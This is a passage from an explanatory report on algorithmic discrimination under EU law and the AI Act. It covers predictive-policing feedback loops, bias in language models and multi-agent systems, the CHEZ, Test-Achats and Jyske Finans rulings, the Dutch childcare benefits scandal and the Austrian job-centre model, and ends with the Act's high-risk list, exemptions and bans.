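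Computer scientists use the term "model multiplicity" when several models are about equally accurate but make different predictions. This matters for indirect discrimination because a company will find it harder to argue that a disadvantage was necessary if someone has looked for and found an equally accurate model that would have caused less of it.

### Feedback loops

Once a system is in use, its outputs can shape the data it later learns from. Lum and Isaac (2016) demonstrated such a feedback loop in *To predict and serve?*, using police data from Oakland, California.

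Researchers studying drug policing in Oakland estimated drug crime without using police data. They combined a national health survey that asked about drug use with a synthetic population, a set of artificial residents that matches the make-up of the real city. By this estimate, drug use was fairly even across Oakland and roughly equal between racial groups. Yet two areas with largely non-white and low-income populations had about 200 times more drug arrests than the areas outside them.

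Lum and Isaac then gave the police records to an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold software to police forces. The algorithm uses only the type, place and time of recorded crimes to predict which places will have the most crime the next day. For 2011, it mostly selected places that the records already over-represented. Black residents would have experienced the resulting patrols at about twice the rate of white residents, although race was not an input.

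At this stage the algorithm had only repeated a pattern in the records. In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the data for the following days. The gap between the predictions for the targeted places and those for the rest of the city kept growing.

If two districts have the same amount of crime, but police happen to have recorded 11 offences in one and 10 in the other, predictive policing software might send the patrol to the district with 11. With the patrol there, police might then record 12 offences a day in that district and 10 a day in the other. After ten days the totals would be 131 and 110. The data would then support the software's first choice much more strongly, even though the patrol had never visited the other district to check.

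In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, Lum responds to critics of the study. One objection is that people do not always use drugs where they live, so home addresses are an imperfect guide to where drug crime happens. Lum accepts that linking the two is an assumption, but considers it reasonable because about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession. Another objection is that PredPol does not predict drug crime. Lum replies that the argument applies to any model that learns from uncorrected police records. Even if the records were representative at first, patrols directed by the algorithm would make them unrepresentative. This reply is convincing about the mechanism, but the simulation does not measure how strong the feedback loop would be in a real city, because its 20% figure was an assumption.

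Hiring tools can create a similar loop. If the warehouse tool rejects everyone from district X, the chain never finds out how well they would have done the job. When the supplier retrains the tool on the chain's later hires, the new data contain nobody from X whose performance could correct the mistake. The Act has a rule on feedback loops in systems that keep learning after release.

### Language models

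An employer does not need its own training data to assess job applicants with a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. It can give the model a CV and a job description and ask for a score. The bias then comes from how the model's developer built it.

Developers build these models in two main stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text and picks up the associations it contains. Suresh and Guttag describe an earlier study of word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. Embeddings trained on text from a particular decade reflected that decade's biases about women and ethnic minorities. In tuning, developers then train the model on example answers or on ratings of its own answers, so that it follows instructions and avoids offensive content.

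Tuning can increase or reduce a model's bias. Marcuzzi and colleagues compared ordinary versions of the Llama and Qwen models with versions trained further in step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning versions were generally fairer, less toxic and less prone to stereotypes, but before compression they did slightly worse on the test with unanswerable questions (4.8 against 3.8 for Llama, and 2.6 against 2.2 for Qwen). *Bias in the Machine* cites research in which tuning reproduced and intensified bias.

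To measure fairness, Marcuzzi and colleagues had the models make decisions about invented people. One test covered 70 situations and compared how likely a model was to decide in favour of people of different sexes or races. In another, the model could either choose which group should receive an advantage or decline to answer. The researchers measured how often it declined and how unevenly it chose between groups. These tests can detect a preference for a group, but they do not measure how a model would rank real CVs.

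Meding points out that developers usually don't know exactly how a language model will be used when they train it, and that some researchers doubt whether such models can produce fair outcomes at all. A company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model may never see the pre-training text, but it can still test how the finished tool scores CVs that differ only in the applicant's name.

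### Systems that interact

Testing each model separately may not be enough to detect bias if several models make a decision together. *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "emergent" for bias that arises from such interaction. Friedman and Nissenbaum (1996) had used the same term for bias that appears only when a system is in use.

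Madigan and colleagues, most of them at Visa, formed groups of three from ten language models. Each group predicted either whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year or whether a bank customer was a high credit risk. For up to five rounds, the models gave their answers and reasons, read each other's, and could revise their own. In one format, models responded to the discussion so far. In the other, each model wrote a draft independently before seeing the others' drafts.

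The table shows the difference in accuracy between men and women for three groups on the income task. A value of 0.10 means ten percentage points.

| Models | Each model alone | First format | Second format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 0.109, 0.108, 0.115 | 0.133 | 0.136 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 | 0.095, 0.108, 0.109 | 0.092 | 0.077 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.109, 0.158, 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.099 |

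Discussion made the gap larger than any single member's in the group with Mistral Nemo, and smaller in the group with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Models with similar accuracy could also have different gaps when tested individually. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were right 79.5% and 79.7% of the time, but Grok's gap between men and women was twice as large.

Discussion usually reduced bias a little. The accuracy gap fell by a median of about 3% on the income task and 8% on the credit task. In the worst 5% of comparisons, however, the gap grew by at least 38% on the income task and 45% on the credit task, and on some other measures bias increased up to tenfold.

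These extremes need caution because the researchers simulated only 12 groups on one task and 8 on the other, which leaves few worst cases, and because a tenfold increase can start from a gap close to zero. The income task used 488 people. If about a third of them were women, as in the full dataset, different answers about four women would be enough to move the gap by 0.02. The finding that one cannot predict a group's bias from its members is better supported than any particular figure for the increase.

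In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used prompts to make individual models favour a group, then measured the effect on the whole system. When every model received the same kind of prompt, the system's bias could exceed the sum of the individual biases. This is evidence that interaction can amplify a shared bias, although deliberately biased prompts are a harsher test than normal use.

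Madigan and colleagues argue that companies should evaluate such a system as a whole instead of relying on tests of its parts. The warehouse chain, for example, might buy one model to summarise CVs and another to rank the summaries. If each supplier tests only its own product, nobody will have checked the ranking the recruiters see.

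## Discrimination law applied to algorithms, 2016 to 2023

Barocas and Selbst wrote about American law. Under the EU's equality directives, a company cannot defend itself by showing that its developers meant no harm. It can usually justify indirect discrimination but not direct discrimination, and lawyers disagree about which of the two has occurred when a model relies on a proxy.

### The dispute over proxies

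Most writers regard algorithmic discrimination as indirect discrimination. Gerards and Xenidis (2021) explain why in *Algorithmic discrimination in Europe*, a report for the European Commission covering 31 countries. Developers usually leave protected characteristics out of the inputs, and a model's output depends on so many correlated variables that it is hard to attribute to a single trait. Indirect discrimination concerns effects, so a claimant can start from the results without knowing how the model works. Lütz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Gender Equality and algorithmic discrimination*, gives the typical example of a recruitment tool that lowers an applicant's "talent score" for part-time work, family leave or a low previous salary. These factors are distinct from sex, but all are more common among women.

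In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023), Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth argue that some common forms of algorithmic bias may be direct discrimination. They accept that indirect discrimination has an important role, but call a narrow focus on it "both normatively undesirable and legally flawed". In lecture slides, Kelly-Lyth describes two ways that algorithmic bias can be direct discrimination, inherent and subjective, using a distinction drawn by the British judge Lord Phillips.

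A criterion is inherently discriminatory if it is inextricably linked to a protected characteristic. In *Dekker* (1990), the EU's Court of Justice treated the refusal to hire a pregnant woman as direct sex discrimination, because only women can be refused work for being pregnant. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) applies this test to algorithms. Amazon's experimental recruitment tool, which marked down graduates of two women's colleges, is a plausible example, because practically everyone who lost points for attending those colleges was a woman, even though most women had not attended them.

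Discrimination is subjective if a protected characteristic influenced the person who made the decision, even unconsciously. A model has no mind to influence, so a claim of subjective discrimination has to rely on people, such as the recruiters whose past decisions became the training labels.

Gerards and Xenidis ask whether a proxy must overlap almost completely with a trait for the two to count as the same thing, or whether 90% or 80% would be enough. The answer also depends on which way the overlap is measured. In the earlier example of a warehouse chain whose tool rejects everyone from district X, 80% of minority applicants live in X, but only 67% of applicants from X belong to the minority. Under *Dekker*, the second figure seems to be the one that matters, since everyone refused because of pregnancy is a woman, although few women are pregnant at any one time. At 67%, the link is far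 from inextricable, but a model that combined the district with first names, schools and languages could get much closer.

The Court was strict about such links in *Jyske Finans* (2017). A Danish lender asked a Danish citizen born in Bosnia and Herzegovina for extra proof of identity that it did not require from citizens born in Denmark. Gerards and Xenidis report that the Court found no direct or inextricable link between country of birth and ethnic origin, because birthplace is only one of several factors that indicate ethnicity. The Court also found no indirect discrimination, because the lender's rule affected people born outside Europe's free-trade area generally and not one particular ethnic group. A model that gave everyone born abroad a lower score might therefore violate neither prohibition.

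### CHEZ: location as a proxy

The leading ruling on location is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (2015). In 1999 and 2000, the electricity company CHEZ installed meters six to seven metres above the ground on pylons in a mainly Roma district of Dupnitsa, Bulgaria, but at 1.7 metres in other districts. CHEZ said it wanted to prevent tampering and illegal connections. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a grocery shop in the district with the high meters, could not check hers and believed CHEZ was overcharging her.

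The Court held that this was direct discrimination if CHEZ had introduced or maintained the practice for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most residents, even though some residents were not Roma. It left the Bulgarian court to establish the facts but listed evidence that court could consider. CHEZ used the high meters only in Roma districts. It had asserted in other cases that Roma were responsible for most of the tampering, and it offered no proof because it considered this common knowledge.

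This test depends on the reason for a rule rather than the degree of overlap, so the origin of a model's weights matters. In the warehouse example, the model gave X a negative weight only because recruiters had been less willing to hire minority applicants, so one can argue that ethnic origin determined the rejections. If the model instead learned from accurate records that people from X leave sooner because of a long bus journey, that argument fails and only a claim of indirect discrimination remains.

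The argument is weak even in the first situation, because *CHEZ* does not settle whether a court can attribute the recruiters' reasons to the supplier of the warehouse tool or to the model. Employees of CHEZ chose the districts and may have had a stereotype in mind, but the supplier may have known nothing about the recruiters' prejudice.

Even if the Bulgarian court found no ethnic reason for the practice, the practice would still be indirect discrimination unless CHEZ could justify it. The Court of Justice said that an "apparently neutral" practice relies on factors "different from and not equivalent to the protected characteristic". Both sides of the dispute can cite this wording, because under it an ordinary proxy such as a district is apparently neutral but a variable equivalent to ethnicity is not. The disadvantage does not have to be especially serious, as long as it falls particularly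 on people of a certain ethnic origin.

Gerards and Xenidis cite *CHEZ* mainly to show that the concept of indirect discrimination can deal with proxies. But the Court considered direct discrimination first, and considered indirect discrimination only in case the national court did not find direct discrimination.

The Court held that the directive also protected Nikolova, who was not Roma, because she suffered the disadvantage alongside her Roma neighbours. By the same reasoning, the 80 applicants from district X who do not belong to the minority could challenge the warehouse tool.

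The Bulgarian court did not have to rule because, according to Open Society Foundations' *Nikolova v CEZ Electricity*, the company agreed to move the meters to an acceptable height before judgment.

### Test-Achats: sex as an accurate predictor

In *Test-Achats* (C-236/09, decided in 2011), the protected characteristic itself was the input. Directive 2004/113/EC prohibited insurers from charging men and women different premiums, but allowed member states to make an exception where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The Court of Justice struck down the exception with effect from 21 December 2012. It ruled narrowly that an exception without a time limit worked against the directive's aim of equal premiums and was therefore incompatible with the Charter's provisions on equality between women and men. As a result, an insurer cannot use sex to set individual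 premiums, even if it improves the prediction.

Insurers can still lawfully use some variables that correlate with sex. In its guidelines on the judgment, the European Commission explained that motor insurers could charge more for cars with larger engines, even if men drive more of them, because engine size is a risk factor in its own right.

That distinction works better for engines than for learned models. Suppose an insurer predicts accidents from hundreds of details about customers' shopping and phone use. Some may improve the prediction only because they reveal a customer's sex. If those details amount to a substitute for sex, the reasoning of Adams-Prassl and colleagues would extend the ban to them. On the majority view, the insurer could try to justify using them, although it could not have tried to justify using sex openly.

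The two rulings support the minority view only in some cases. A court could find direct discrimination where a variable is practically equivalent to a protected characteristic, or where its use can be traced to a decision based on that characteristic. A variable that is moderately correlated with the characteristic and has its own connection to the outcome, such as engine size, fits indirect discrimination better.

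### Accuracy as a justification

An employer accused of indirect discrimination can defend a model by arguing that it has a legitimate aim, such as hiring people who will stay. The employer can then argue that the model is appropriate because it predicts reasonably well who will stay, and that the disputed variable is necessary because the predictions would be worse without it.

Gerards and Xenidis worry about the range of justifications this test allows. They expect indirect discrimination to become a "refuge" for cases where nobody can show how a model treated a protected characteristic. Companies would then benefit by default from an open-ended test, and the outcomes of these cases would be harder to predict.

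Companies can easily raise the accuracy defence because developers select variables for their predictive value. The company also chooses the target and supplies the labels, so a system may score well only because it reproduces past discrimination, as at St George's. A court that accepts the accuracy figure without asking what it measures could end up treating past discrimination as a justification for repeating it.

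Suppose the warehouse chain uses a tool to predict which applicants will stay for two years. With the district as an input, the tool is right about 740 of 1,000 applicants and rejects 160 of the 200 from the minority. Without the district, it is right about 730 and rejects 100 from the minority. Using the district therefore adds ten correct predictions and 60 rejections of minority applicants. The chain wins if the court considers only whether the district improves accuracy, but it could easily lose if the court also weighs that gain against the harm.

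The Court of Justice required that weighing in *CHEZ*. It held that courts must interpret justification strictly where a difference in treatment concerns ethnic origin. CHEZ had to prove that tampering had occurred and that a major risk remained. The national court then had to examine whether less restrictive measures would work. The Bulgarian equality body pointed out that other electricity companies had returned their meters to a normal height. Even if no alternative was as effective, the harm could still be disproportionate. The Court thought it was, partly because the practice applied to everyone in the district although most residents had done nothing wrong.

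That reasoning is a problem for predictive models, which always judge people partly by what similar people have done. But the high meters were also publicly humiliating, and courts may give less weight to a low position in a ranking that only a recruiter sees. The critics are right that accuracy alone should not be a sufficient defence, and the legal test does require more, provided that national courts apply all of it.

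### Why software cannot apply the test

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell conclude in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* that developers may be unable to build the EU's legal test for discrimination into software and check every model before release. The EU's non-discrimination directives contain no numerical threshold for discrimination. Courts decide in each case whom to compare, how large a difference must be, how serious the harm is and which statistics are relevant. Wachter and colleagues call this approach "contextual equality" and regard its flexibility as intentional and valuable.

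If a tool rejects 4% of women and 2% of men, women are twice as likely to be rejected. But it accepts 96% of women and 98% of men, which looks like a minor difference. Software can calculate both comparisons, but it cannot determine which one a court should prefer when the decision concerns a job, a loan or a discount. If developers make that choice, they can pick the measure that suits them best, and they take over a judgment that belongs to the courts.

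Wachter and colleagues also point out that discrimination law has relied on people noticing when something is wrong. Nikolova could see the meters on their pylons, but a job applicant ranked 300th usually can't see how the tool treated anyone else, and may not even know there was a ranking. The groups that a model disadvantages may also differ greatly from those that courts are used to protecting. Wachter and colleagues therefore want courts and companies to use consistent statistical evidence, and propose a measure that judges would interpret.

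Their argument is strongest for indirect discrimination, because no formula can settle whether ten better predictions justify 60 more rejections. By contrast, software can easily check whether sex is an input to an insurance pricing model, and *Test-Achats* established that insurers may not charge men and women different premiums because of their sex. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023) addressed the same problem by setting out where computer scientists' notions of fairness coincide with EU non-discrimination law and where they differ.

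### Gaps in the directives

None of these arguments helps someone whose situation falls outside the directives. In their survey, Gerards and Xenidis identify several problems beyond the uneven coverage of traits and areas of life described earlier.

Advertising is one of them. Gerards and Xenidis cite an experiment in which researchers placed job advertisements on Facebook with neutral targeting. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, 75% Black for taxi driver jobs and 90% male for lumberjack jobs. They think EU law probably covers job advertisements, because these affect access to employment. But Directive 2004/113/EC, which covers sex discrimination in goods and services, excludes the content of advertising, and it is unclear whether this also exempts an algorithm that decides who sees an advertisement. Personalised prices raise a similar doubt,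 because the directives cover goods and services available to the public, and a company might argue that an offer made to one customer is not available to the public.

The directives also have closed lists of protected characteristics. In *Kaltoft* (2014), a case about a dismissed childminder, the Court refused to add obesity to the list. Obesity was protected only if it amounted to a disability. The Charter's open list did not change this, because the Court would not extend the directive to other traits by analogy. Income and education are not listed either, although models often use them or variables that reveal them.

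In *Parris* (2016), the Court held that a combination of age and sexual orientation could not amount to discrimination if neither did so separately. The case concerned a pension scheme that paid a survivor's pension only if the member had entered into a partnership before 60. This rule particularly disadvantaged older gay men such as David Parris, who was already over 60 when Ireland introduced civil partnerships for same-sex couples.

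A model can easily produce such a pattern. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply to the warehouse chain, and the tool accepts the following numbers:

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 30 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Minority | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Total | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

The tool accepts half of the men, half of the women, half of the ethnic majority and half of the ethnic minority. Testing for sex or ethnicity alone would show no difference, although a minority woman is less than half as likely to be accepted as a majority woman. Gerards and Xenidis note that the Court has taken combined effects into account in other rulings without recognising them as a separate kind of discrimination. The EU's Pay Transparency Directive of 2023 recognises discrimination based on a combination of sex and another protected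 characteristic, but only for pay.

An algorithm can single out a group that has no name in law or everyday life. Gerards and Xenidis mention dog owners, whom a system might treat differently because owning a dog correlates with interest in certain advertisements. Such categories can also change as a model learns. Gerards and Xenidis suggest adding new protected characteristics or making the lists open-ended. It is debatable whether equality law should protect dog owners, who have no history of exclusion. But if many lenders or employers used the same variable, the people it described could be rejected almost everywhere and have no claim under the directives.

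### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authorities' fraud system shows the practical effect of excluding nationality from the directives. The system scored applications for childcare benefit, and officials examined those with the highest scores. One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch national. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Officials had also used nationality in their own searches for organised fraud.

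The authorities stopped payments to many families and often demanded the whole benefit back, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. *Legal Protection Against Algorithmic Discrimination in Europe* (Xenidis, 2025) describes how difficult it was for those wrongly accused to find out why the system had classified them as fraudsters, let alone challenge the decision. In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, which found violations of fundamental principles of the rule of law and criticised ministers, parliament, the administrative courts and the tax authorities. The government resigned in January 2021. In December of that year, the data protection authority fined the tax authorities €2.75 million. They had also kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationality long after they should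 have deleted them, and in 2018 still held such data on 1.4 million people.

The model helped determine whom officials investigated, but a separate rule meant that a family could lose its entire benefit over a small mistake. Because that rule did not come from the model, a fairer model would have spread the same harsh treatment more evenly.

The data protection authority based its findings on privacy law. *Jyske Finans* would have hindered a claim under Directive 2000/43/EC, because people without Dutch nationality belong to many ethnic groups. Citizens of other EU countries can rely on separate rules against nationality discrimination, but these generally do not protect people from elsewhere. Evidence of ethnic disadvantage came later, in 2022, when the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that the tax authorities had selected parents of foreign origin for checks relatively more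 often than other parents.

### The Austrian job-centre algorithm

In the Austrian case nobody needed to look for a proxy, because sex was an input. The public employment service, AMS, wanted to predict jobseekers' prospects so that it could decide how much support to give them. Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, who developed the model, published one version of it in 2018. It uses the same kind of formula as the simple warehouse model, with a constant of 0.10 and weights that include the following:

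| Characteristic | Weight |
|---|---|
| Woman | −0.14 |
| Care responsibilities, counted only for women | −0.15 |
| Aged 50 or over | −0.70 |
| Health impairment | −0.67 |
| Citizen of a country outside the EU | −0.05 |

This version estimates the chance of finding at least three months' work within seven months. For a man under 30 whose other values are zero, the sum is 0.10 and the probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.10)), or about 52%. For an otherwise identical woman, the sum is −0.04 and the probability is 49%. If both have children to look after, the man's probability stays at 52% and the woman's falls to 45%.

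AMS planned to divide jobseekers into three groups. The top group would be people with more than a 66% chance in this calculation, and the bottom group would be those with less than a 25% chance of six months' work within two years. Costly support such as training would go mainly to the middle group. The deduction for women could therefore help a woman by moving her from the top group to the middle, where she might get more support, or harm her by moving her from the middle to the bottom, where she might lose access to training. According to Xenidis, a 2020 study by Allhutter and colleagues showed that the system discriminated against groups including single mothers and jobseekers with a migration background.

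AMS argued that the model only described existing disadvantages in the labour market. That may accurately describe where the weights came from, but accuracy is a defence to indirect discrimination, whereas this formula treated men and women differently by design. The rule on care responsibilities is especially hard to defend, because a father and a mother with the same duties received different scores. The number of women who would have lost support cannot be calculated from the published weights. In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority ordered AMS to stop using the system, before its planned nationwide introduction in 2021, and the dispute then went to court.

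## Drafting and scope of the Act, 2021 to 2024

The European Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021, three months after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. It had considered options ranging from a voluntary label to mandatory requirements for every AI system, and chose binding rules for high-risk systems only, which it expected to keep compliance costs to a minimum. In the memorandum accompanying the proposal, the Commission predicted that testing, risk management and human oversight would reduce the risk of "erroneous or biased AI-assisted decisions" in areas such as education, employment, law enforcement and the courts. It thought many diligent companies already met the requirements.

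### From proposal to law

National governments adopted their negotiating position in the Council on 6 December 2022. The Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022), a press release, describes many of the revised requirements as "more technically feasible and less burdensome" and gives data quality as an example. Parliament adopted its own position on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament and Council record of the procedure.

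Negotiators reached an informal agreement on 9 December 2023. Parliament approved it on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May. The Act was signed on 13 June and published in the Official Journal on 12 July, according to europeansources.info. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its duties took effect later.

The table compares the Commission's proposal and the amendments of the European Parliament (2024) with the final Act.

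| | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of data | "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete" | Relevant, sufficiently representative, "appropriately vetted for errors" and as complete as possible for the intended purpose | Relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the intended purpose |
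| Biases to look for | "possible biases" | Those likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, especially through feedback loops | Almost the same as Parliament's version |
| Response to biases | No specific duty | Measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them | Same as Parliament's version |
| Risks to manage | "known and foreseeable risks" | Risks to health, safety, fundamental rights ("including equal access and opportunities"), democracy, the rule of law and the environment | Risks to health, safety or fundamental rights |

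Few providers could have met the Commission's standard for data. The warehouse chain's archive, for example, will never be complete because it contains no evidence of how rejected applicants would have done the job. The Council and Parliament wanted a duty that companies could fulfil. The final text keeps the Commission's standard as a goal, but a provider that falls short can argue that it did its best.

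The Commission's version required providers to examine their data for any bias, including the warehouse tool's error about graduates of one small training college. The final Act covers only biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, so a provider can ignore the warehouse tool's error unless it is likely to have one of those effects. The final Act also requires providers to act on the biases they find, which the Commission's version did not.

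Both the Council and Parliament added fundamental rights to the article on risk management. After this change, a software company could no longer plausibly argue that the article covered only safety risks, of which a CV-screening tool poses few. However, the Commission's draft had already required instructions for use to mention risks to fundamental rights.

The final Act left out two of Parliament's other proposals. One was a general principle that everyone who develops or uses AI should make their "best efforts" to avoid unlawful discrimination and unfair bias. Leaving it out made less difference than it might have, because the amendment itself ruled out new obligations for systems outside the high-risk rules. The other would have allowed a contract to make the deployer responsible for breaches of the data article if only the deployer had access to the data.

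### Uses on the high-risk list

Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make a system high-risk. The rules also bind companies outside the EU if the output of their systems is for use in the EU. They do not apply to systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. These are the listed uses most relevant to discrimination:

| Area | Listed uses |
|---|---|
| Work | Targeting job advertisements, filtering applications, evaluating candidates, deciding on promotion or dismissal, allocating tasks by behaviour or personal traits, monitoring performance |
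| Education | Deciding on admission, evaluating learning, choosing a level of education, detecting cheating in tests |
| Credit | Assessing creditworthiness, except to detect financial fraud |
| Insurance | Assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance |
| Public benefits and services | Evaluating eligibility, and granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming benefits |
| Policing | Assessing a person's risk of offending or becoming a victim, lie detection, evaluating evidence, profiling during investigations |
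| Migration | Lie detection, assessing risks posed by travellers, examining asylum, visa and residence applications, identifying people |

The Act's recitals state that systems used in recruitment, education and credit may perpetuate "historical patterns of discrimination", for example against women, disabled people or ethnic minorities. They also mention financial exclusion and discrimination in connection with life and health insurance, and state that a policing system trained on poor data may single people out unfairly.

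The list would now cover several of the cases described earlier, including the St George's program, Amazon's experimental tool and the Dutch system for scoring benefit claims. The exception for fraud detection applies only to credit, so it would not have helped the Dutch tax authorities. The Austrian model probably qualifies too, although its operator might dispute that job training is an "essential" public service.

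The cover note to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) records that governments added life and health insurance to the list of high-risk uses and removed three others, including "crime analytics" by police. The insurance entry goes further than the equality directives, because the duty to look for bias covers harm to fundamental rights and the Charter covers disability. A health insurer would have to look for bias against disabled customers, even though those customers might be unable to challenge it under the directives.

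### The exemption in Article 6(3)

A system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it has no material influence on decisions. It must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence those decisions without proper human review.
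- It prepares for an assessment that is on the list.

The Commission's proposal had no exemption for systems on the high-risk list. The Council wanted one for systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision, because it thought the list would otherwise capture harmless software. Parliament preferred to exempt systems that posed no significant risk. A provider that considered its system exempt would have had to notify an authority, which could object within three months. Providers that misclassified a system and sold it before that deadline would have faced fines.

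Under the final Act, providers classify their own systems. They must document their reasons before selling a system, register it in an EU database and show the documentation to authorities on request. An authority may therefore discover a wrong classification only after the system is in use.

The main safeguard is that a listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people. Under the GDPR, profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, health, behaviour or economic situation. The warehouse tool does this whenever it scores an applicant, so its supplier cannot use the exemption, even if a recruiter makes every final decision.

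Software that only converts CVs to a common layout would probably be exempt. A language model that summarises CVs for a second model to rank is harder to classify. Its supplier could call the summary a preparatory task, but a summary that describes someone as "unlikely to stay long" evaluates that person. If the supplier wrongly treats the model as exempt, its data might never be examined for bias, even though slanted summaries would distort the ranking.

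The 2026 amendment did not change the exemption, the profiling rule or the uses listed in Annex III. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, shows that the change in scope concerns AI in regulated products. Software that only assists users, improves performance or adds convenience no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. This change will rarely matter for recruitment, credit or benefits, where the 16-month delay to the duties for listed uses matters more.

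### Banned practices

Article 5 prohibits some practices outright. Its original bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and three of them clearly relate to discrimination.

The ban on social scoring covers systems that evaluate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. It applies if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. For example, a housing company could not reject tenants because of a score based on their friends and hobbies, but the ban does not prevent a bank from using payment history to decide on a loan. The Commission wanted to ban only scoring by or for public authorities, but the Council extended the ban to private companies. A claimant does not need a protected characteristic, so the ban can help people the equality directives do not cover, such as the poor.

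The Act also bans using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction rests solely on profiling or on an assessment of personality traits and characteristics. The recitals give nationality, place of birth, place of residence and level of debt as examples of such characteristics. In *Jyske Finans*, the Court refused to equate place of birth with ethnic origin. Parliament had proposed a broader ban that would also have covered predictions from a person's location or past criminal behaviour. The word "solely" in the final text narrows the ban considerably. Police may use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime, and systems that do not rely solely on profiling are high-risk instead of banned.

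The third ban prohibits companies and authorities from using biometric data, such as facial images, to infer a person's race, sexual orientation, sex life, union membership, or political, religious or philosophical views. Parliament's version was also wider here, covering characteristics such as gender, ethnicity and citizenship status, according to *EP's Amendments to the AI Act* (Pingen, 2023). The final ban does not cover sex, age or disability. Software that classifies faces as male or female, like the programs tested in *Gender Shades*, therefore remains lawful in principle, but Annex III treats sorting people by protected attributes as high-risk.

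The biometric ban does not cover the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired datasets. This helps with bias testing, because a developer may need to label photos by skin colour to check whether some groups are missing. Data protection law still restricts such labelling. The exception for police is harder to justify on anti-discrimination grounds, since it lets them categorise biometric data by the same sensitive traits.

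Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) notes that the 2026 amendment added two bans, effective 2 December 2026, on AI that produces sexual images of people without their consent and AI that produces child sexual abuse material. Neither ban concerns biased training data.

### General-purpose models

General-purpose models, such as large language models, can perform many tasks, and other companies can build them into their products. The Act requires little of the models' developers on bias. Under Annex XI, they must document where their data came from, how they selected it and, "where applicable", their methods for detecting identifiable biases. They do not have to correct the biases they find. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from this documentation unless their model poses a systemic risk.

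The full documentation is for the authorities, and a company that builds a recruitment tool on the model gets a shorter description under Annex XII, which covers the type and origin of the data but not the methods for detecting bias. As the provider of a high-risk system, the company bears the full duties for the tool, even though it knows less than the model's developer about how any bias arose.

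Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The definition of systemic risk, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, includes negative effects on fundamental rights that can spread "at scale across the value chain". If hundreds of recruitment tools relied on a model that consistently marked down women's CVs, the risk might meet this definition. The recitals mention harmful bias and discrimination as possible systemic risks. But the risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and older and smaller models can be just as biased.

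### Discriminatory uses outside the list

Annex III is narrower than discrimination law in several areas. The Racial Equality Directive covers housing, but Annex III does not list tools that screen tenants for private landlords. It also omits motor insurance and prices that vary by postcode, like those of the Princeton Review. It includes job advertisements but not advertisements for flats.

In predictive policing, the Act regulates predictions about individuals. It neither bans forecasts for places, such as PredPol's, nor classifies them as high-risk, so the high-risk rules on feedback loops would not apply to them.

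The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) acknowledges that harmful bias can arise outside the high-risk category. Its example is software that scores applications for public permits or licences, which can keep certain groups from public services. The amendment lets developers and users of such systems process sensitive data to look for bias, under strict conditions, but does not require them to check for bias.

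The Commission can add uses to Annex III if they pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed, but only within the areas the annex names. Parliament had wanted to let it add new areas too. Tenant screening might fit under "essential private services". Personalised prices for tutoring or shopping probably would not, so Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act to cover them.

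## The duty to examine training data

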